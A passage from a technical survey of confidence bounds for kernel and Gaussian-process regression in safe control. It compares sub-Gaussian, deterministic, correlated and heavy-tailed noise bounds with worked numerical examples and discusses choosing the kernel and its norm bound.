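The repair needs a slightly different noise condition. Given everything up to the choice of xᵢ, including all earlier noise, εᵢ must still be sub-Gaussian with scale R. The controller may use past noise as it likes, but it cannot foresee the next error. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, built confidence sets on this condition for least squares. For kernels, the argument begins by separating x from the noise with another Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this time inside the RKHS:

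|εᵀh(x)| ≤ (σ(x)/√λ)·√Q, with Q = εᵀK(K + λI)⁻¹ε.

We now only need to bound the random number Q. The matrix in Q normalises the noise by the data collected so far, hence the name "self-normalised".

For any fixed function g, each measurement contributes a factor exp( g(xᵢ)εᵢ/R − g(xᵢ)²/2 ). Since xᵢ is known before εᵢ arrives, the noise condition gives this factor a conditional mean of at most 1. The running product of the factors is therefore a nonnegative supermartingale, like the fortune of a gambler who never has favourable odds. The probability that such a fortune ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ, whatever the betting strategy.

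The final step averages the product over functions g drawn from a Gaussian process with covariance k/λ. This is purely a device of the proof and assumes nothing about f. The average is again a fortune of the same kind, and a Gaussian integral shows that it equals exp(Q/(2R²)) / √det(I + K/λ). Requiring it to stay below 1/δ gives Q ≤ R²( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ). The ignorance term is at most Bσ(x), so with probability at least 1 − δ, for every x and after every measurement,

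|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x), with β = B + (R/√λ)√( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

Fiedler and colleagues (2024) derive a bound of this type from Abbasi-Yadkori's 2013 doctoral thesis and say that machine-learning researchers have rarely used the result.

In the example, the determinant is 8,848, its logarithm is 9.09, and β = 6.28. The bound is 2.17 at x = 0.5 and 6.28 at x = 3. At x = 0.5 the bound exceeds the prediction of 1.19, so the conservative rule now rejects this setting, which it accepts under the pointwise bound, Proposition 2 and the grid bound.

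The error bound at x = 3 is absurdly large, because the norm bound alone confines f to the range from −2 to 2, so a prediction of 0.01 cannot be wrong by more than 2.01. Anyone who uses the error bound can cap it at |μ(x)| + B√k(x, x) without lowering the confidence level.

A little algebra recovers more. Noise enters the prediction only through the bumps centred at the measured inputs, so the Cauchy–Schwarz step needs only the part of the bump at x that these bumps can reproduce. The rest has squared length P²(x) and drops out. This replaces σ(x) in the noise term by √(σ²(x) − P²(x)) and leaves the probability argument unchanged:

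|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ B√( σ²(x) − λ‖h(x)‖² ) + (R/√λ)√( σ²(x) − P²(x) )·√( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

For adaptive inputs, the result is 1.02 at x = 0.5 and 2.01 at x = 3. Where data are dense, P(x) is close to zero and this form has little advantage in the noise term.

### Information gain

The determinant measures how much new ground the measurements covered. It factorises over them:

ln det(I + K/λ) = Σᵢ ln( 1 + σ²ᵢ₋₁(xᵢ)/λ ),

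where σ²ᵢ₋₁ is the posterior variance just before measurement i. A reading in unexplored territory adds a lot, and a repeated reading adds little. In the example the reading at 0 contributes 4.62 and the reading at 1 contributes 4.47.

The information gain γ is half of this logarithm, maximised over all possible sets of n inputs. Theorists need γ to know the width of the bound before the data exist. Once the data are available, it is better to use the determinant for the actual inputs, because half its logarithm is never larger than γ and needs no maximisation. Fiedler and colleagues (2021) recommend this for control, where the known limits on γ are often only asymptotic and give no number.

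How fast γ grows depends on the kernel. For the squared-exponential kernel on d-dimensional inputs, Chowdhury and Gopalan quote a rate of (ln n)^(d+1). For the Matérn kernels, whose functions have only finitely many derivatives, the known bounds on γ grow as a power of n, and the exponent is larger for rougher functions and more dimensions.

### How the bounds compare

The oldest of the well-known bounds is from *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* by Srinivas, Krause and colleagues (2009). Chowdhury and Gopalan restate its scaling factor as √(2B² + 300γ ln³(t/δ)), where t is the index of the next measurement and √λ must be a hard limit on the size of the noise. If the noise in the example never exceeded 0.1, this factor would be about 507 and the error bound at x = 0.5 would be about 175, even though the function stays between −2 and 2. *Streaming kernel regression with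 provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (2017) describes the bound as "quite loose".

Chowdhury and Gopalan removed the logarithmic factor and the large constant and allowed sub-Gaussian noise. Their factor is β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))), with γ taken over the readings so far. This factor became the usual choice in analyses of safe tuning. According to the 2024 paper by Fiedler and colleagues, it is valid only for λ > 1, or for λ ≥ 1 if the kernel matrix is always invertible, so it does not apply to the example, where λ is 0.01.

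| Bound | Measured inputs | Noise | Growth with n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivas and colleagues | adaptive | at most √λ in size | σ(x) times √γ (ln n)^1.5 |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | adaptive | conditionally sub-Gaussian, λ ≥ 1 | σ(x) times √γ |
| Abbasi-Yadkori | adaptive | conditionally sub-Gaussian, any λ > 0 | σ(x) times √(ln det), at most √(2γ) |
| Fiedler and colleagues (2021) | fixed | independent, sub-Gaussian | ‖h(x)‖ times √n |
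| Teutsch and colleagues | fixed | independent, sub-Gaussian | ‖h(x)‖ times √(ln n) |

The last column refers to the noise part of each bound. That part can still shrink as data accumulate, because σ(x) and ‖h(x)‖ decrease near the data. Teutsch and colleagues also cover other kinds of noise.

Teutsch and colleagues offer a version that holds after every measurement and recommend it for safe Bayesian optimization, where algorithms choose their inputs based on past readings. However, they state in a footnote that they treat the inputs as deterministic, which is why the last row lists them as "fixed". Their proof therefore does not cover inputs chosen adaptively.

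In the same paper, Teutsch and colleagues compared the sizes of three of these bounds by simulation. In each of 100 runs, they drew 1,000 inputs uniformly from an interval, square or cube with sides of length 10, and integrated each bound over the whole domain after each new point. They used the squared-exponential kernel with length scale 1, B = 5 and δ = 0.001. The noise stayed within ±0.01, ±0.1 or ±1, and λ was the square of that limit.

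The grid bound gave a smaller region than Abbasi-Yadkori's in every scenario, and its advantage grew with the dimension. With few data points, the bound of Fiedler and colleagues sometimes gave an even smaller region, by up to 7.5% on average, but it worsened quickly as the number of points grew. The missing factor 1/λ hardly matters here because a grid fine enough to make up for it would widen the noise term by only a few per cent.

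The grid bound's advantage grows with dimension, even though the grid needs many more points, because 1,000 random points leave most of the cube unexplored and those regions dominate the integral. There the grid bound stays close to B = 5, while Abbasi-Yadkori's bound multiplies a σ(x) near 1 by a factor that keeps growing. The factor grows because, at a noise limit of 0.1, every isolated reading adds ln(101) = 4.6 to the log-determinant. Capping Abbasi-Yadkori's bound at what the norm already guarantees would remove much of the measured gap. The inputs in the experiment were also independent of the noise, so part of that bound's width came from a protection this test did not need. The comparison is good evidence for the grid bound with fixed data, but it is little guide to adaptive tuning.

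### Checking a printed formula

Several papers state these formulas with different conventions or with errors, some of which matter. The 2021 theorem of Fiedler and colleagues for adaptive inputs lacks the factor 1/√λ, which their 2024 paper restores. In the example, omitting the factor gives β = 2.33 and an error bound of 0.80 at x = 0.5, which is narrower than the bound for a single input fixed in advance. The bound without the factor is false. If f is zero everywhere and the noise is normal with standard deviation 0.1, the actual error exceeds this bound at x = 0 or x = 1 in about 4% of data sets, above the limit of δ = 1%.

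The 2024 paper by Fiedler and colleagues gives Abbasi-Yadkori's bound with the determinant instead of its square root, which doubles the ln det term. This error doesn't compromise safety because it only makes the bound larger (2.50 instead of 2.17 at x = 0.5).

Omitting the factor 1/√λ from the noise term (R/√λ)σ(x) is a dangerous mistake, but a scaling test catches it. If the kernel and λ are both multiplied by a constant c > 0, the weights and the prediction stay the same, σ(x) is multiplied by √c, and the RKHS norm of f is divided by √c. A correct bound must also stay the same. The term (R/√λ)σ(x) does, whereas Rσ(x) is multiplied by √c.

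Notation also varies between papers. Vakili and colleagues define γ without the factor ½ and write the ridge parameter as λ². Copying β from one paper and γ from another can easily introduce an error of a factor of √2 or 1/√λ.

### Does adaptivity have to cost √γ?

A uniform bound needs only a factor of order √(d ln n + ln(1/δ)) when the inputs are fixed, but the best known factor for adaptive inputs contained √γ, which can be a power of n for Matérn kernels. In 2021, Vakili and colleagues asked whether the larger factor is necessary or the proofs are just loose. They expected that a term of order d ln n could replace γ.

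The size of β matters because it affects the bound on regret, the total shortfall of a tuning algorithm against the best setting. The standard analysis multiplies β by √(nγ), which gives a regret bound of order γ√n. For rough functions, γ can exceed √n, and the bound then does not show that the algorithm improves with time.

In November 2026, Hu and Simchi-Levi proved in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* that the expectation does not hold in general. They did so by constructing a case in which adaptive measurement does significant harm. Earlier work had settled a continuous-time version and the case of finitely many parameters, where the two rates can't be distinguished.

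Each input in this construction has two coordinates, a number a between −1 and 1 and an angle b. The kernel is the sum of a linear kernel in a and a periodic kernel in b, so the regression divides the readings between a slope and a periodic curve. The true function is −Ba. The angles follow a fixed schedule of 20 passes over the same equally spaced points. The design is adaptive only in a, which it sets before each measurement to a weighted sum of all past noise values, cut off at −1 and 1. After the regression has fitted its periodic curve, the remaining noise is correlated with these values of a, and the regression fits this correlation as a slope.

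At the point (1, 0), fixed before any data arrive, the error then exceeds a constant times (B + (R/√λ)√γ)σ(x) with probability at least 6/11, once n is large enough. Abbasi-Yadkori's bound has the same order, so for this kernel the best possible factor is known up to a constant:

B + (R/√λ)√( γ + ln(1/δ) ).

Here γ grows as n^(1/(2s)), where s > ½ is the smoothness of the periodic kernel. With s = 1, increasing the number of readings from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the √γ term by about 3.

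This does not contradict the logarithmic growth in Teutsch and colleagues, because their proof treats the weights as constants, while the weights in Hu and Simchi-Levi's construction depend on the noise. Uniformity over x does not explain the difference, since the failure occurs at a single point fixed in advance. The grid bound would eventually be wrong more than half the time on these data.

The result is a worst case over kernels and designs, and the design is adversarial because it uses the true function to compute the noise exactly. It remains open whether a Matérn or squared-exponential kernel on its own can suffer the same inflation. The question matters less for the squared-exponential kernel, because its γ grows only as a power of ln n. The theorem also concerns intervals centred on the ridge prediction with a width proportional to σ(x), so a different construction might do better.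 Still, anyone who wants to use a logarithmic factor with adaptive data in a safety claim now has to show why their particular kernel or design permits it.

### Which bound to use

In the example, the bounds lead to these limits on the error and on the safety margin f(0.5):

| Bound | error at x = 0.5 | f(0.5) is at least | error at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pointwise | 0.93 | 0.25 | 2.01 |
| Fiedler and colleagues (2021) | 1.02 | 0.16 | 2.01 |
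| Teutsch and colleagues, corrected | 1.16 | 0.02 | 2.03 |
| Abbasi-Yadkori | 2.17 | −0.98 | 6.28 |
| Abbasi-Yadkori with √(σ² − P²) | 1.02 | 0.17 | 2.01 |

All of them rule out x = 3. The controller may use x = 0.5 if the engineers decided to measure at 0 and 1 before they saw any reading. If they chose the second input because of the first reading, only the last two rows apply, and the usual form of Abbasi-Yadkori's bound rules out x = 0.5.

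The choice of bound therefore depends first on whether any measured input depended on earlier noise. If one did, or if nobody kept a record, the bound to use is Abbasi-Yadkori's with the actual determinant, in the refined form where data are sparse. If none did, and the candidate settings form a list drawn up beforehand, the bound to use is the pointwise one, with δ divided by the length of the list. For a continuous range of settings with fixed inputs, one can compute both the bound of Fiedler and colleagues and the grid bound, and take the narrower. Neither width depends on the readings, so choosing one bound for the whole range does not lower the confidence level. Switching between them from one input to the next requires both to hold, so each must be computed at δ/2.

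The ridge parameter λ can also be chosen freely, as long as it is not tuned on the readings. In the example, raising λ from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts the usual form of Abbasi-Yadkori's bound at x = 0.5 from 2.17 to 1.32, while the prediction falls only from 1.19 to 1.11. The bound still exceeds the prediction, so the setting remains forbidden, but the gap shrinks from 0.98 to 0.21.

An algorithm that must adapt can sometimes avoid the larger factor by working in batches. It chooses all of a batch's inputs in advance and fits the model to that batch alone. Vakili and colleagues note that the bounds for fixed inputs then apply within each batch. But this discards the readings from earlier batches, which is hard to accept when one reading takes a day, as in the heating example.

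## Bounds for noise that is bounded, correlated or heavy-tailed

The sub-Gaussian bounds require errors that average to zero, are rarely large and do not carry over from one reading to the next. Real sensors break these conditions. A thermometer mounted too close to a radiator reads too high every time. A minute-long gust of wind pushes every reading taken during it the same way. An adversary can choose errors that mislead the controller. A distance sensor may be accurate for hours and then measure the wrong object.

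Correlated errors can make the bound fail far more often than δ. Suppose engineers take 100 readings at x = 0 during one gust, so all of them share the same error, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1. The pointwise bound assumes independent errors and, for δ = 0.01, limits the error of the average to 0.033. The actual error exceeds this limit in about 74% of data sets instead of 1%.

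| What goes wrong | What one must know instead | Bound that still applies |
|---|---|---|
| readings have a bias | a limit on each error, bias included | deterministic |
| errors persist | a limit on each error, or on how strongly errors correlate | deterministic, or correlated sub-Gaussian |
| an adversary picks the errors | a limit on each error or on their total | deterministic |
| large errors occur rarely | how fast the tails fall, or the variance | sub-exponential or variance-based |

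One can also combine the rows. If each reading has sub-Gaussian noise plus a bias of at most b, adding b‖h(x)‖₁ to the sub-Gaussian bound accounts for the bias, where ‖h(x)‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

### Hard limits on each error

Suppose that no error exceeds a known limit E. The noise that reaches the prediction is then at most E‖h(x)‖₁, so

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ B√( σ²(x) − λ‖h(x)‖² ) + E‖h(x)‖₁.

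This bound is deterministic. If the assumptions hold, it is certain to hold at every input and after every measurement, even if earlier noise influenced the choice of inputs or some readings were discarded after inspection.

Such a bound is not always wider than a probabilistic one. Since ‖h(x)‖₁ is at most √n‖h(x)‖, its noise term never exceeds the pointwise sub-Gaussian term with R = E and δ = 0.01 when there are at most ten readings. With more readings, the deterministic term can be larger because, like the one in Proposition 2 of Fiedler and colleagues, it does not account for errors cancelling.

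Maddalena and colleagues derived a bound that also uses the measured values. Write s̃ for the interpolant through the noisy readings. With one limit E for all readings and their ridge parameter converted, the bound is

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ P(x)√( B² + Δ − ‖s̃‖² ) + E‖K⁻¹k(x)‖₁ + |s̃(x) − μ(x)|.

The first term is the tighter noise-free bound given earlier, which contains the norm of the interpolant through the exact readings. That norm is unknown, but the smallest value its square could take, if each reading can move by up to E, is ‖s̃‖² − Δ. Computing Δ requires solving one quadratic program per data set. The second term bounds how far noise can move the interpolant, and the third is the known gap between the interpolant and the ridge prediction.

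With E = 0.1, the three terms at x = 0.5 are 0.54, 0.11 and 0.01, which add up to 0.67. Replacing the square root with B avoids the quadratic program. Maddalena and colleagues found that this barely loosened the bound in their experiments, but with only two readings it raises the bound to 0.80.

This bound can widen when data are added because its second term contains K⁻¹ without a ridge parameter, and K is nearly singular when two inputs lie close together. Adding a third reading at x = 0.1 to the example raises the noise term at x = −0.5 from 0.11 to 1.01, because the interpolant extrapolates the slope between two readings that are very close together. Maddalena and colleagues saw the same effect with 625 readings of a function of two variables and errors of up to 0.5. The average bound was 2.10 when the inputs formed a grid and 3.60 when they were random. Adding 44 readings along the boundary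 to the random set reduced it to 2.66.

Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2024), in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, avoid the problem by keeping the ridge weights:

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ σ(x)√( B² − c ) + E‖h(x)‖₁,

where c is the smallest value of (y − v)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹(y − v) over all error vectors v within the limits. Any λ > 0 is allowed, and the kernel matrix need not be invertible. With λ = 0.01, the third reading raises the noise term at x = −0.5 only to 0.39.

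### The worst case as an optimisation problem

Both bounds add up separate worst cases that may not be able to occur together. One can instead ask directly for the largest value of f(x) that is consistent with everything known:

maximise f(x) over all functions f and noise vectors ε, subject to
f(xᵢ) + εᵢ = yᵢ for every reading,
‖f‖² ≤ B²,
εᵀPⱼε ≤ Γⱼ² for every j.

The known matrices Pⱼ and limits Γⱼ describe the noise. A matrix that picks out a single reading sets a hard limit on the error in that reading. The identity matrix limits the sum of all squared errors, called the noise energy. Lahr, Köhler and colleagues (2025) solved the problem for one energy limit in *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise*. Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026) extended the solution to functions with several outputs and to any number of such constraints, each confining the noise to an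 ellipsoid, in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*.

The solution starts by merging the constraints. Choose a positive number σⱼ for each noise constraint, divide that constraint by σⱼ², and add them all to the norm constraint:

‖f‖² + Σⱼ εᵀPⱼε/σⱼ² ≤ B² + Σⱼ Γⱼ²/σⱼ².

With this single constraint the problem has a closed-form solution, which looks like the edge of a Gaussian process interval:

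f(x) ≤ μ(x) + βσ(x), with β² = B² + Σⱼ Γⱼ²/σⱼ² − yᵀK̂⁻¹y.

Here K̂ = K + (Σⱼ Pⱼ/σⱼ²)⁻¹ replaces K + λI in the formulas for μ(x) and σ(x). For hard limits on each reading, this adds σ₁², …, σₙ² to the diagonal of K. The σⱼ² take the place of the noise variances in a Gaussian process, but nothing here is random and they are free parameters.

The last term is the part of the allowance that fitting the readings uses up, like ‖s‖² in the noise-free factor √(B² − ‖s‖²). Here the allowance covers both the function and the noise.

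Any choice of the σⱼ gives a valid bound, because every function and noise vector that satisfies the separate constraints also satisfies their weighted sum, so merging the constraints cannot lower the maximum. Because the original problem is convex, strong duality implies that some weighting gives exactly the original maximum, possibly only in the limit as a σⱼ goes to zero or infinity. No smaller bound is possible without further information. Lahr and colleagues also prove in the 2026 paper that every stationary point is a global minimum, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a poor one. Stopping early still gives a valid bound, since any σⱼ does.

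The lower limit is μ(x) − βσ(x), and it has its own best σⱼ. In the example, E = 0.1 limits the energy to at most 0.02. With a single σ², f(0.5) is then guaranteed to be at least 0.47 for σ² = 0.01, 0.54 for σ² = 0.03 and 0.44 for σ² = 0.1. Two earlier closed-form bounds are special cases. Hashimoto and colleagues fixed σ² = E², and Yang and colleagues fixed σ² = nE².

| Bound for errors of at most 0.1 | f(0.5) is at least | f(3) is at least |
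|---|---|---|
| norm bound plus E‖h(x)‖₁ | 0.40 | −1.99 |
| Maddalena and colleagues | 0.52 | −1.61 |
| Reed and colleagues, deterministic | 0.51 | −1.61 |
| σ² = E² | 0.47 | −2.07 |
| σ² = nE² | 0.53 | −1.82 |
| optimal | 0.54 | −1.61 |

All of these permit x = 0.5 and rule out x = 3. At x = 0.5, the worst case for the optimal bound is a sensor that reads 0.1 too high both times, which is a constant bias. The optimal bound also shows that the controller may use x = 0.5 as long as neither reading is off by more than 0.49. That limit on sensor error may be easier to justify in a safety argument than a claim about the shape of the noise distribution.

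Deterministic bounds lose their advantage when there are many readings and the noise is independent. Lahr and colleagues tested this in the 2025 paper with up to 1,000 random inputs, a norm bound of 1, and truncated normal noise of at most 0.01. With few readings, their bound was much narrower than Abbasi-Yadkori's at 99% confidence. As readings were added, their bound stopped narrowing, while Abbasi-Yadkori's kept shrinking and eventually became the narrower. Lahr and colleagues warn that this shrinkage may be misleading if the noise is biased or correlated.

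The stagnation arises partly because the energy limit allows one reading to contain the entire error. A hard limit E on the error in each reading can give a tighter bound. If an engineer measures repeatedly at one input, the value of f there must lie within E of every reading, so two readings that differ by nearly 2E determine it almost exactly. Noise spread evenly between −E and E soon produces such a pair, but noise that stays well inside those limits does not.

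### Wind on a quadrotor

In the 2026 paper, Lahr and colleagues tested their bound on a simulated quadrotor whose acceleration depends on its tilt angle in an unknown way. Each measurement gives two components of the acceleration, both disturbed by wind. The wind force can reach 4.0 horizontally but only 0.5 vertically, so the possible forces form a flat ellipse, which rotates relative to the vehicle as it tilts. Older methods can use only one limit for all readings, which here has to be 4.0.

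The experiment compared a general convex solver, 100 steps of gradient descent on the σⱼ, an iterative method by Scharnhorst and colleagues that finds the optimum for a single limit, and the closed form by Reed and colleagues. A suboptimality of 0 means the best possible bound, and 1 means a bound no better than the one obtained without data.

| Method | Wind limit | Mean suboptimality, 100 / 1,000 points | Mean time in seconds, 100 / 1,000 points |
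|---|---|---|---|
| convex solver | ellipse | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.66 / 303 |
| gradient descent | ellipse | 0.00 / 0.15 | 1.46 / 5.1 |
| Scharnhorst and colleagues | single | 0.22 / 0.19 | 0.02 / 2.7 |
| Reed and colleagues | single | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.01 / 0.05 |

Describing the wind accurately improved the bound by about a fifth of the gap between the optimal bound and the bound without data. The closed form is fast enough for a control loop but loses most of the improvement possible from the data. Its worst suboptimality was 2.09, so anyone who uses it should cap it at the bound given by the norm alone.

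With 1,000 points, gradient descent had not converged after 100 steps, because more than 95% of the best σⱼ are infinite. A reading with an infinite σⱼ does not affect the worst case at that input. Its result at that point was still slightly better on average than the exact optimum for a single limit. The exact elliptical bound took five minutes on average, which is too slow for most online use.

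### Certified safety probabilities

Reed and colleagues also give a probabilistic bound for independent, zero-mean noise of magnitude at most E. It replaces E‖h(x)‖₁ with the pointwise sub-Gaussian term E‖h(x)‖√(2 ln(2/δ)). They used both versions to certify that an unknown system stays in a safe region.

The certificate is a barrier function, a non-negative function of the system's state that is at least 1 at every unsafe state and at most a small number a at the start. If its expected value rises by at most b per time step, the probability of staying safe for N steps is at least 1 − (a + Nb). Checking this rise requires knowing where the system can go next, so Reed and colleagues divided the safe region into cells and used the error bound to limit the values of f in each cell. When the error bound is wide, they have to assume that the system may move towards unsafe states, which raises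 b.

For an inverted pendulum under an existing controller, the certified probability of staying safe for one step was 0.499 with the bound by Hashimoto and colleagues, 0.923 with the paper's deterministic bound and 0.999 with its probabilistic bound. Over ten steps, the Hashimoto bound gives no guarantee, and the one-step barrier for the deterministic bound gives only 0.23. The probabilistic bound still certified 0.999, with a stated confidence of 95%. On a linear system with four state variables, the one-step probabilities were 0.749, 0.827 and 0.999, in the same order.

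Two gaps in the argument weaken these numbers. The 95% confidence applies to each input separately, but the barrier needs the bound to hold across all 1,600 cells of the pendulum's safe region at once. Reed and colleagues state a uniform version, but their proof only enlarges the pointwise bound to its largest value in a cell, which does not make it hold at all inputs at once. Covering just one input per cell for both outputs would make the noise term about 1.8 times as wide. The certificate might still hold with this wider term, but nobody has shown that.

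The other gap is that Reed and colleagues changed the kernel but kept the norm bound of the ordinary one. They used deep kernel learning, which passes the inputs through a trained neural network before comparing them. They justified keeping the bound by checking that the new kernel's smallest value was larger. But making inputs more similar under the kernel can increase a function's norm. If the network maps two inputs to the same point, a function that takes different values at them has no finite norm under the new kernel. This gap also affects the deterministic certificate.

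Their comparison with other probabilistic bounds also needs caution. On a two-dimensional linear test system with an ordinary kernel, their bound averaged 0.57 and Abbasi-Yadkori's averaged 5.72. But they computed Abbasi-Yadkori's bound with a looser formula, which replaces the log-determinant with (n − 1)/λ. This replacement alone would raise β from 6.28 to 12.5 in the running example. The looser formula makes the bound much larger when λ is small, and they ended up using a λ slightly above 1.

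### Correlated noise

If errors persist but average to zero over many data sets, a probabilistic bound is still possible. Teutsch and colleagues describe the noise by a matrix C such that every weighted sum sᵀε is sub-Gaussian with scale √(sᵀCs). For one input fixed in advance, the noise term becomes

√( h(x)ᵀC h(x) ) · √(2 ln(2/δ)).

For independent noise, C = R²I, which gives the earlier formula. For the 100 readings in a single gust, every entry of C is 0.01, and the noise term is 0.33 instead of 0.033 because averaging these readings doesn't reduce the noise.

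The engineers need not know C exactly, since any larger matrix C′ (one for which C′ − C has no negative eigenvalues) also gives a valid bound. If they know only that each error is sub-Gaussian with scale R, they can use R‖h(x)‖₁√(2 ln(2/δ)), which holds however the errors are correlated. A version for all x uses the same grid as before, with the same 1/λ correction to the allowance for gaps between grid points. The inputs must again be independent of the noise, so the result does not cover a controller that senses a gust and chooses where to measure next because of it.

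### Heavier tails

Rare large errors call for different assumptions. If the errors have a hard limit E and a much smaller standard deviation s, Teutsch and colleagues use Bernstein's inequality, which gives the noise term

s‖h(x)‖√(2 ln(2/δ)) + (2/3)E‖h(x)‖∞ ln(2/δ),

where ‖h(x)‖∞ is the largest absolute weight. The sensor that is exact 99% of the time and otherwise off by 1 has E = 1 and s = 0.1. After 1,000 readings at one input, the term is 0.014 for δ = 0.01. Using only the hard limit, the sub-Gaussian formula gives 0.10, and with the sensor's true sub-Gaussian scale of 0.31 it gives 0.032.

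Noise without a hard limit may still be sub-exponential, which means that the sub-Gaussian condition with scale ν holds only for |s| < 1/α, where s now denotes the variable in that condition. The tails can then fall as slowly as exp(−c/(2α)) instead of exp(−c²/(2ν²)). The weakest assumption Teutsch and colleagues consider is a limit on the variance alone, which they handle with Chebyshev's inequality. Both cases still require independent errors with mean zero.

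| Known about the noise | Noise term at one fixed input | Factor at δ = 0.01 | Factor at δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| sub-Gaussian scale R | R‖h(x)‖√(2 ln(2/δ)) | 3.26 | 5.39 |
| sub-exponential ν and α | the larger of ν‖h(x)‖√(2 ln(2/δ)) and 2α‖h(x)‖∞ ln(2/δ) | 3.26 or 10.6 | 5.39 or 29 |
| standard deviation s | s‖h(x)‖/√δ | 10 | 1,000 |

In the example, if we know only that s = 0.1, the error bound at x = 0.5 rises from 0.93 to 1.47. This exceeds the prediction of 1.19, so the controller may no longer use the setting. With ν = α = 0.1, the bound is 1.27, which also rules out the setting.

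The gap between the sub-Gaussian and variance-based factors is much larger for a uniform bound. On a grid of 150,000 points, the sub-Gaussian factor is 5.98 and the variance-based factor is about 5,500, because the latter grows with the square root of the number of grid points rather than the square root of its logarithm. Teutsch and colleagues suggest using the pointwise version instead, which gives a weaker guarantee. A simpler alternative keeps the bound uniform and needs no grid. The expected noise energy is at most ns², so by Markov's inequality it exceeds ns²/δ with probability at most δ. Otherwise, the noise term is at most s‖h(x)‖√(n/δ) at all inputs simultaneously. The factor √(n/δ) is 14 for two readings and 316 for 1,000. This argument also covers correlated noise and adaptive inputs, as long as every squared error has an expectation of at most s².

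Another option is truncation, which sets every reading above a threshold to zero before fitting. The version by Teutsch and colleagues restores the logarithmic dependence on the grid, but it requires a bound on the size of f, and the threshold rises as data accumulate.

A simulation compared these bounds on a one-dimensional system with centred chi-squared noise, which is sub-exponential. The controller had up to 1,000 noisy readings of the unknown part of the dynamics. At each of 1,000 test states, it searched for an input that would meet a safety constraint for every function within the error bound. With the sub-exponential bound, it found one at 71.6% of the states after all 1,000 readings. With the newer truncation bound, the rate fell to zero after 50 readings. It never found one with the variance-based grid bound or with an older truncation bound by Chowdhury and Gopalan. The sub-exponential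 bound covered less than a tenth of the area of the newer truncation bound and less than a hundredth of the area of the older one.

To obtain this width, the engineers need to know ν and α, which describe errors too rare to appear in a short record. They knew both values in the simulation, but on a real machine they would have to justify them from the physics of the sensor.

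## Choosing the kernel and the norm bound

Every bound so far takes the kernel and B as given, and engineers can't detect a wrong choice of either by looking at the resulting error bound. They can learn about a sensor's noise by measuring a known quantity, but they have no such test for B, because the norm of f depends on f's values at every input, including those where nobody has measured.

### What the readings reveal about B

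If the readings are exact, the norm of f is at least the norm of the interpolant, which is 1.30 in the example. Noise weakens this bound. With probability 0.99, the noise vector has a length of at most 0.42, and the smallest norm of any function that comes that close to both readings is 0.94. The readings therefore rule out only values of B below 0.94 at 99% confidence.

A finite set of readings gives no upper limit on the norm of f. The downward bump −2 exp(−(x − 3)²) has norm 2, but exact readings of it at 0 and 1 give an interpolant of norm 0.04. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* states that f belongs to the RKHS if and only if the norms of its interpolants stay below one constant for all finite sets of inputs. No finite data set can establish that such a constant exists.

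The decision in the example depends on the missing upper limit on the norm. Under the 2021 bound by Fiedler and colleagues for fixed inputs (Proposition 2), the controller may use x = 0.5 only if B is at most 2.47. The readings fit a norm of 1 and a norm of 4 equally well. If the noise is normal and f has the worst possible shape for x = 0.5, but norm 3 instead of the assumed 2, the bound fails there in about 43% of data sets, although its nominal failure rate is at most 1%. With norm 4, it fails in almost every data set.

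### Doubling and halving B and the length scale

Write the kernel as exp(−(x − x′)²/ℓ²), where the length scale ℓ is 1 in the example. Proposition 2 then gives the following at x = 0.5:

| Assumption | prediction | error at most | f(0.5) is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = 2, ℓ = 1 | 1.19 | 1.02 | 0.16 |
| B = 1, ℓ = 1 | 1.19 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| B = 4, ℓ = 1 | 1.19 | 1.72 | −0.53 |
| B = 2, ℓ = 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.93 | −1.18 |
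| B = 2, ℓ = 2 | 1.10 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The bound becomes too narrow if B is too small or the length scale is too long. At x = 0.5, doubling the length scale narrows it more than halving B does.

A length scale that is too long can make the controller accept an unsafe setting. Suppose the engineers use ℓ = 1 and B = 2, but the correct length scale is 0.5. Some function of norm 2 in the space for ℓ = 0.5 passes through both readings and falls to −0.39 at x = 0.5, where the engineers' lower bound is 0.16.

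In theory, no B is large enough for this function, because it has no finite norm in the space for ℓ = 1. A squared-exponential bump exp(−x²/s²) belongs to the space for length scale ℓ only if s is greater than ℓ/√2, so the space for ℓ = 1 excludes every bump with s = 0.5, even on a short interval.

A length scale that is too short does less harm, because the space for a shorter length scale contains the space for a longer one. If the user underestimates the length scale of a squared-exponential kernel, the function keeps a finite norm, but the norm can grow by a factor of up to (true length scale / assumed length scale)^(d/2) for d-dimensional inputs. For example, 2 exp(−x²) has norm 2 when ℓ = 1 and norm 2.46 when ℓ = 0.5. Fiedler and colleagues conclude from the containment that their adaptive bound holds without change in this case, but that conclusion needs correcting to account for the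 larger norm.

To be safe after halving the length scale, the engineers would have to raise B from 2 to 2.83, which raises the error bound at x = 0.5 from 1.93 to 2.64. With ten inputs, halving every length scale multiplies the required B by 32.

### Engineering knowledge and safety margins

Engineers often know the range of a quantity and how steeply it can change. These facts mostly give a lower bound on B. In the example, a function of norm B stays within ±B and has a slope of at most √2·B, so a slope of 5 anywhere would show that B is at least 3.5. With the squared-exponential kernel, limits on range and slope give no upper bound on B. A function can satisfy any such limits and still have a kink, in which case it has no finite norm.

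Rougher kernels allow the reverse inference. For the Laplace kernel exp(−|x − x′|) on an interval from a to b, the norm has an explicit formula:

‖f‖² = ½( f(a)² + f(b)² ) + ½ ∫ ( f(x)² + f′(x)² ) dx.

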